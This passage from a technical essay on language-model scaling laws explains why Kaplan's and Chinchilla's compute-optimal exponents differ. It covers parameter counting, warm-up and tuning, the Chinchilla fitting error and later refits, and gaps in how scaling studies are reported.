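Whether a jump was predictable depends partly on what the forecaster measured. On 3-digit addition, a straight line through the whole-answer scores of the 6B and 13B GPT-3 models gives about 32% at 175B, far below the actual 80%. A line through the estimated per-digit scores passes 100% before 175B. This overshoots the 93% per digit implied by the actual result, but a forecaster using it would have expected a large improvement.

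## Kaplan and Chinchilla: when the trend line itself is in doubt

A model can also look exceptional because the trend line is wrong. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The best model for that much compute would have about 500 billion parameters according to a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, but about 50 billion according to a rule that DeepMind published two years later. GPT-3 is therefore roughly three times too small by OpenAI's formula and three times too large by DeepMind's rule.

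The formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study usually called Chinchilla after the model they built. Both groups studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, and both found that the best model size grows as a power of compute, C^a. Since C ≈ 6ND, the best amount of text grows as C^(1 − a).

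| Study | Exponent a | Ten times the compute | A thousand times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.73 | model × 5.4, text × 1.9 | model × 155, text × 6.5 |
| Chinchilla | 0.50 | model × 3.2, text × 3.2 | model × 32, text × 32 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their trend line by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, the larger model trained with about the same compute. The newer line was the better guide, but researchers took two more years to work out why the older one was so different.

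### From a loss function to an exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues describe a model's pre-training loss with this function:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. With fixed compute, a larger model reduces the size penalty but leaves less compute for text, which raises the data penalty. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

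a = β / (α + β)

If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, a is 0.5, and model size and text should grow in the same proportion. If a is higher, the size penalty shrinks more slowly than the data penalty, so more of any extra compute should go into size.

### Which parameters to count

Every language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of their parameter counts, which Hoffmann and colleagues did not, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that this omission, together with the small size of Kaplan's models, explains most of the gap.

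The embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the model. The rest grows with roughly the cube of the width, because developers usually make wider models deeper too. If N is the number of other parameters, the total is approximately

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where Pearce and Song estimated the constant from the Chinchilla models, which have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The formula gives these shares:

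| Other parameters | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% |
| 10 billion | 102 million | 1% |

Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters without embeddings, so leaving embeddings out of the count mattered a lot for many of them. In the smallest models, the total parameter count grows only as the cube root of N, the count without embeddings. Measured against N, the size penalty therefore shrinks at the rate α/3 instead of α, and the exponent becomes β / (α/3 + β). The values from a later refit of the Chinchilla data, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give an exponent of 0.76 for the smallest models, compared with 0.51 for large ones.

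Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's study by taking Chinchilla's loss function, limiting it to Kaplan's range of model sizes and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The resulting exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 counting embeddings and 0.74 without them. They advise researchers to report total parameters.

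Embeddings still matter in small models today, as the published figures for *Gemma 2* show:

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding parameters | 0.59 billion | 0.92 billion | 1.18 billion |
| Other parameters | 2.02 billion | 8.32 billion | 26.05 billion |
| Embeddings as share of total | 23% | 10% | 4% |

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, eight times Chinchilla's. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings would make up 23% of a model with Chinchilla's vocabulary only if the model were as small as 85 million parameters. The 27B model is 10.4 times as large as the 2B with embeddings and 12.9 times as large without them. Leaving out embeddings therefore widens the family's size range on a logarithmic axis by about 9% and makes its slope about 8% flatter, which is far too little to explain the reversed slope in the poisoning experiment. Leaving them out could matter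 more when comparing families, because the 2B model would move noticeably to the left while a model with a small vocabulary would hardly move.

A proportional error in model size does little harm. If every parameter count is 15% too high, all the points move the same distance on a logarithmic axis and the slope stays the same. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found errors of roughly this kind in the Chinchilla paper. For all 50 models listed, its parameter counts differed from those given by a standard formula, by 3.6% to 15.2%. Refitting with either set still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. But adding or subtracting the same number from every count changed the slope. With changes of up to 40 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embeddings has a similar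 effect, because it removes a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

### Warm-up, tuning and each factor's share

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the gap by experiment. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters in a close copy of Kaplan's set-up, then changed one thing at a time. They did this on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2:

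| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, using a table as large as the embedding table. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer uses its whole table for every token. Ignoring this layer understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest.

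The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should have finished training before the warm-up ended. These small models had to train on extra text to get past it, so the best model for a small budget appeared smaller than it should have, which made the trend line steeper.

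Tuning matters for a similar reason. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of about half a million tokens for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would then get only about 190 updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size.

Learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training, explains little of the difference between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably suspected it because Kaplan's schedule was planned for about 130 billion tokens. In a run measured long before that point, the learning rate had hardly fallen, so the loss was higher than it needed to be. But correcting the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the tuned set-up reached Chinchilla's exponent without any decay. Pearce and Song also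 found that decay made little difference in their tiny models.

Without the decay step, which the final set-up does not use, the drop divides as follows:

| Cause | Share on RefinedWeb | Share on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the output layer | 38% | 48% |
| Shortening the warm-up | 31% | 28% |
| Tuning for each size | 31% | 25% |

The shares could differ if the changes were made in another order. They also describe the drop from Kaplan's raw exponent, 0.88, rather than from the better-known 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues got from 0.88 to 0.73 by calculating how much compute each model would have needed with a smaller batch, so 0.73 already accounts for much of the tuning problem. Porian and colleagues got a similar exponent, 0.717, by keeping their tuned settings and restoring the old way of counting and the long warm-up. Those two factors therefore explain nearly all of the gap between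 0.73 and 0.50.

Pearce and Song reached 0.74 by changing only how they counted parameters, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the warm-up, because the effect of counting depends on the model sizes in the study. The models they trained had fewer than 5 million parameters, and their simulation went down to 790 parameters, where embeddings make up nearly the whole model. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly Kaplan's compute budget, about a thousand times that of Pearce and Song's experiments, so their breakdown is the better guide to what happened in Kaplan's study. In both accounts, the errors come mainly from the small models, which have enough leverage to change the slope of the whole line.

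### The odd fit inside the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their exponent in three ways. Finding the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the loss function to the final losses of all the runs gave 0.46. Although the three exponents are close, the fitted function recommends about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which they had trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

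Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the loss-function fit. They work at Epoch AI, a research group, and did not have the original data. Instead they recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the paper, reading size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They left five outliers out of their main fit:

| Constant | Chinchilla paper | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
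|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refit agrees with the other two methods and recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so the loss function itself was not at fault.

The published uncertainty was stranger than the published exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, only 0.001 wide. The 80% interval from the refit is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval of 0.001 would need about 50² × 240, or 600,000, training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. (The refit's interval is closer to 0.046 before rounding, which brings the figure down to about 500,000 and makes no difference to the argument.)

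Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original researchers, later confirmed that the cause was a fitting program that stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvement becomes very small. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The program also stopped too early when they estimated the uncertainty by refitting to random resamples of the data. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits looked almost identical and the interval came out far too narrow.

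Rounding caused a separate problem. The Chinchilla paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, rounding raises the data penalty from 0.30 to 0.34, or 13%. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also had to replace the printed exponents to match the Chinchilla paper's tables. Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit to the recovered data, but early stopping produced the advice to use 70 tokens per parameter.

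Including the five outliers changes some of the fitted constants much more than others. These runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Including them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530 and β from 0.366 to 0.452, but a stays at 0.51 and the recommended ratio rises only to about 26 tokens per parameter. A difference in β between two model families could therefore come from a few badly undertrained runs rather than a real difference in how the families learn from data.

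### Reading the points again in 2026

Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss only to within about 0.01, because the figure's colour scale had 256 shades. Errors in reading the figure might therefore have widened their interval. Sun and Xiao (2026) removed that objection in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. A figure stored as vector graphics contains the coordinates of every point, and their software reads these directly. They recovered 115 runs from another plot in the Chinchilla paper, where height shows the loss, and refitted the function. The estimate of a was about 0.50, and its interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001.

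This confirms the correction but isn't an independent experiment, because the points come from the same DeepMind study. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the fit to each resample from the constants already fitted to the full data. This common shortcut should be harmless if the program then runs until it finds the best fit. Their account is compatible with Borgeaud's, since in both cases the constants stay too close to where they started.

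The same problem appears in other work. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted the 245 recovered runs starting from Chinchilla's published constants and got almost the same constants back, although a wider search found a better fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 900 fits of Kaplan's loss function. In 183 of them, the program adjusted only the exponents and left the other two of the four constants at their starting values.

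Even a properly fitted line becomes very uncertain far beyond its data. At 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A model of that scale with 10 tokens per parameter would therefore not be an exception to the trend.

The shape of the line is also still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's loss function with a newer one. When fitted to a full set of training runs, the two predicted the most distant models about equally well, with errors of 2.5 for Chinchilla's function and 2.3 for the newer one. When fitted to a reduced set, their errors were 9.8 and 1.6.

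### One badly behaved model

Most model families have far fewer members than the Chinchilla study had runs, so their trend lines are less reliable. For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time using a family's smaller models to predict the loss of its largest.

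A single anomalous model could produce large errors. In the Pythia family, adding the 2.8B model made the prediction worse, even though it was closer in size to the target than the models already in the fit. Cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it, did not reveal the problem. The researchers attribute such cases to chance differences between training runs, which can change the loss by up to about 4%.

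An error of that size can grow when the trend is extrapolated. Suppose three models are spaced a factor of ten apart in size, and a straight line fitted to their losses on logarithmic axes is used to predict the loss of a fourth model ten times larger than the largest. If the largest of the three has a loss 4% too high, the prediction is about 5.3% too high. With five models evenly spaced over the same range, the same error raises the prediction by 4%. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models. They prefer adding new sizes to repeating runs at one size, because each new size also brings a new random start.

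They also recommend using losses recorded during training, except those from the first 10 billion tokens. For Pythia and Meta's OPT, this reduced the prediction error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Losses from early in each run can therefore distort the trend line, as can one unusual model.

Borrowing a scaling trend from other model families has worked in some cases and failed in others. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from an earlier study and estimated only the remaining constants from the new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1B model predicted the 7B model's loss to within 1%. For OPT, predictions of the 175B model's loss were off by 37% when made from the 8.7B model and still off by 15% when made from the 30B model. OPT-175B would look like a large exception to the borrowed trend, but the trend itself could be wrong.

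### What published studies leave out

Readers can check a trend line only if the researchers explain how they made it. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many reported each part of the work:

| Information | Papers |
|---|---|
| A numerical scaling law | 45 |
| How they trained the models | 40 |
| What the variables in the equation mean | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models | 29 |
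| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Of the 51 papers, 23 do not explain how they fitted their curves, including Kaplan's. Most of the papers that say how many data points they used relied on fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues also fitted many lines of their own to see which choices mattered. Training every size with the same learning rate, instead of the best one for each, changed the results dramatically, as did leaving out all their models above about 100 million parameters. In their fits to Porian and colleagues' models, excluding embeddings from the parameter count changed the line substantially, and the difference grew with scale. Excluding them only from the compute made little difference.

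That makes the definition of model size one of the most important details to report, but 15 of the 51 papers don't explain how they counted parameters or compute. A reader of those papers can't tell whether a small model with a large vocabulary is off the trend line or only in the wrong place on the horizontal axis.
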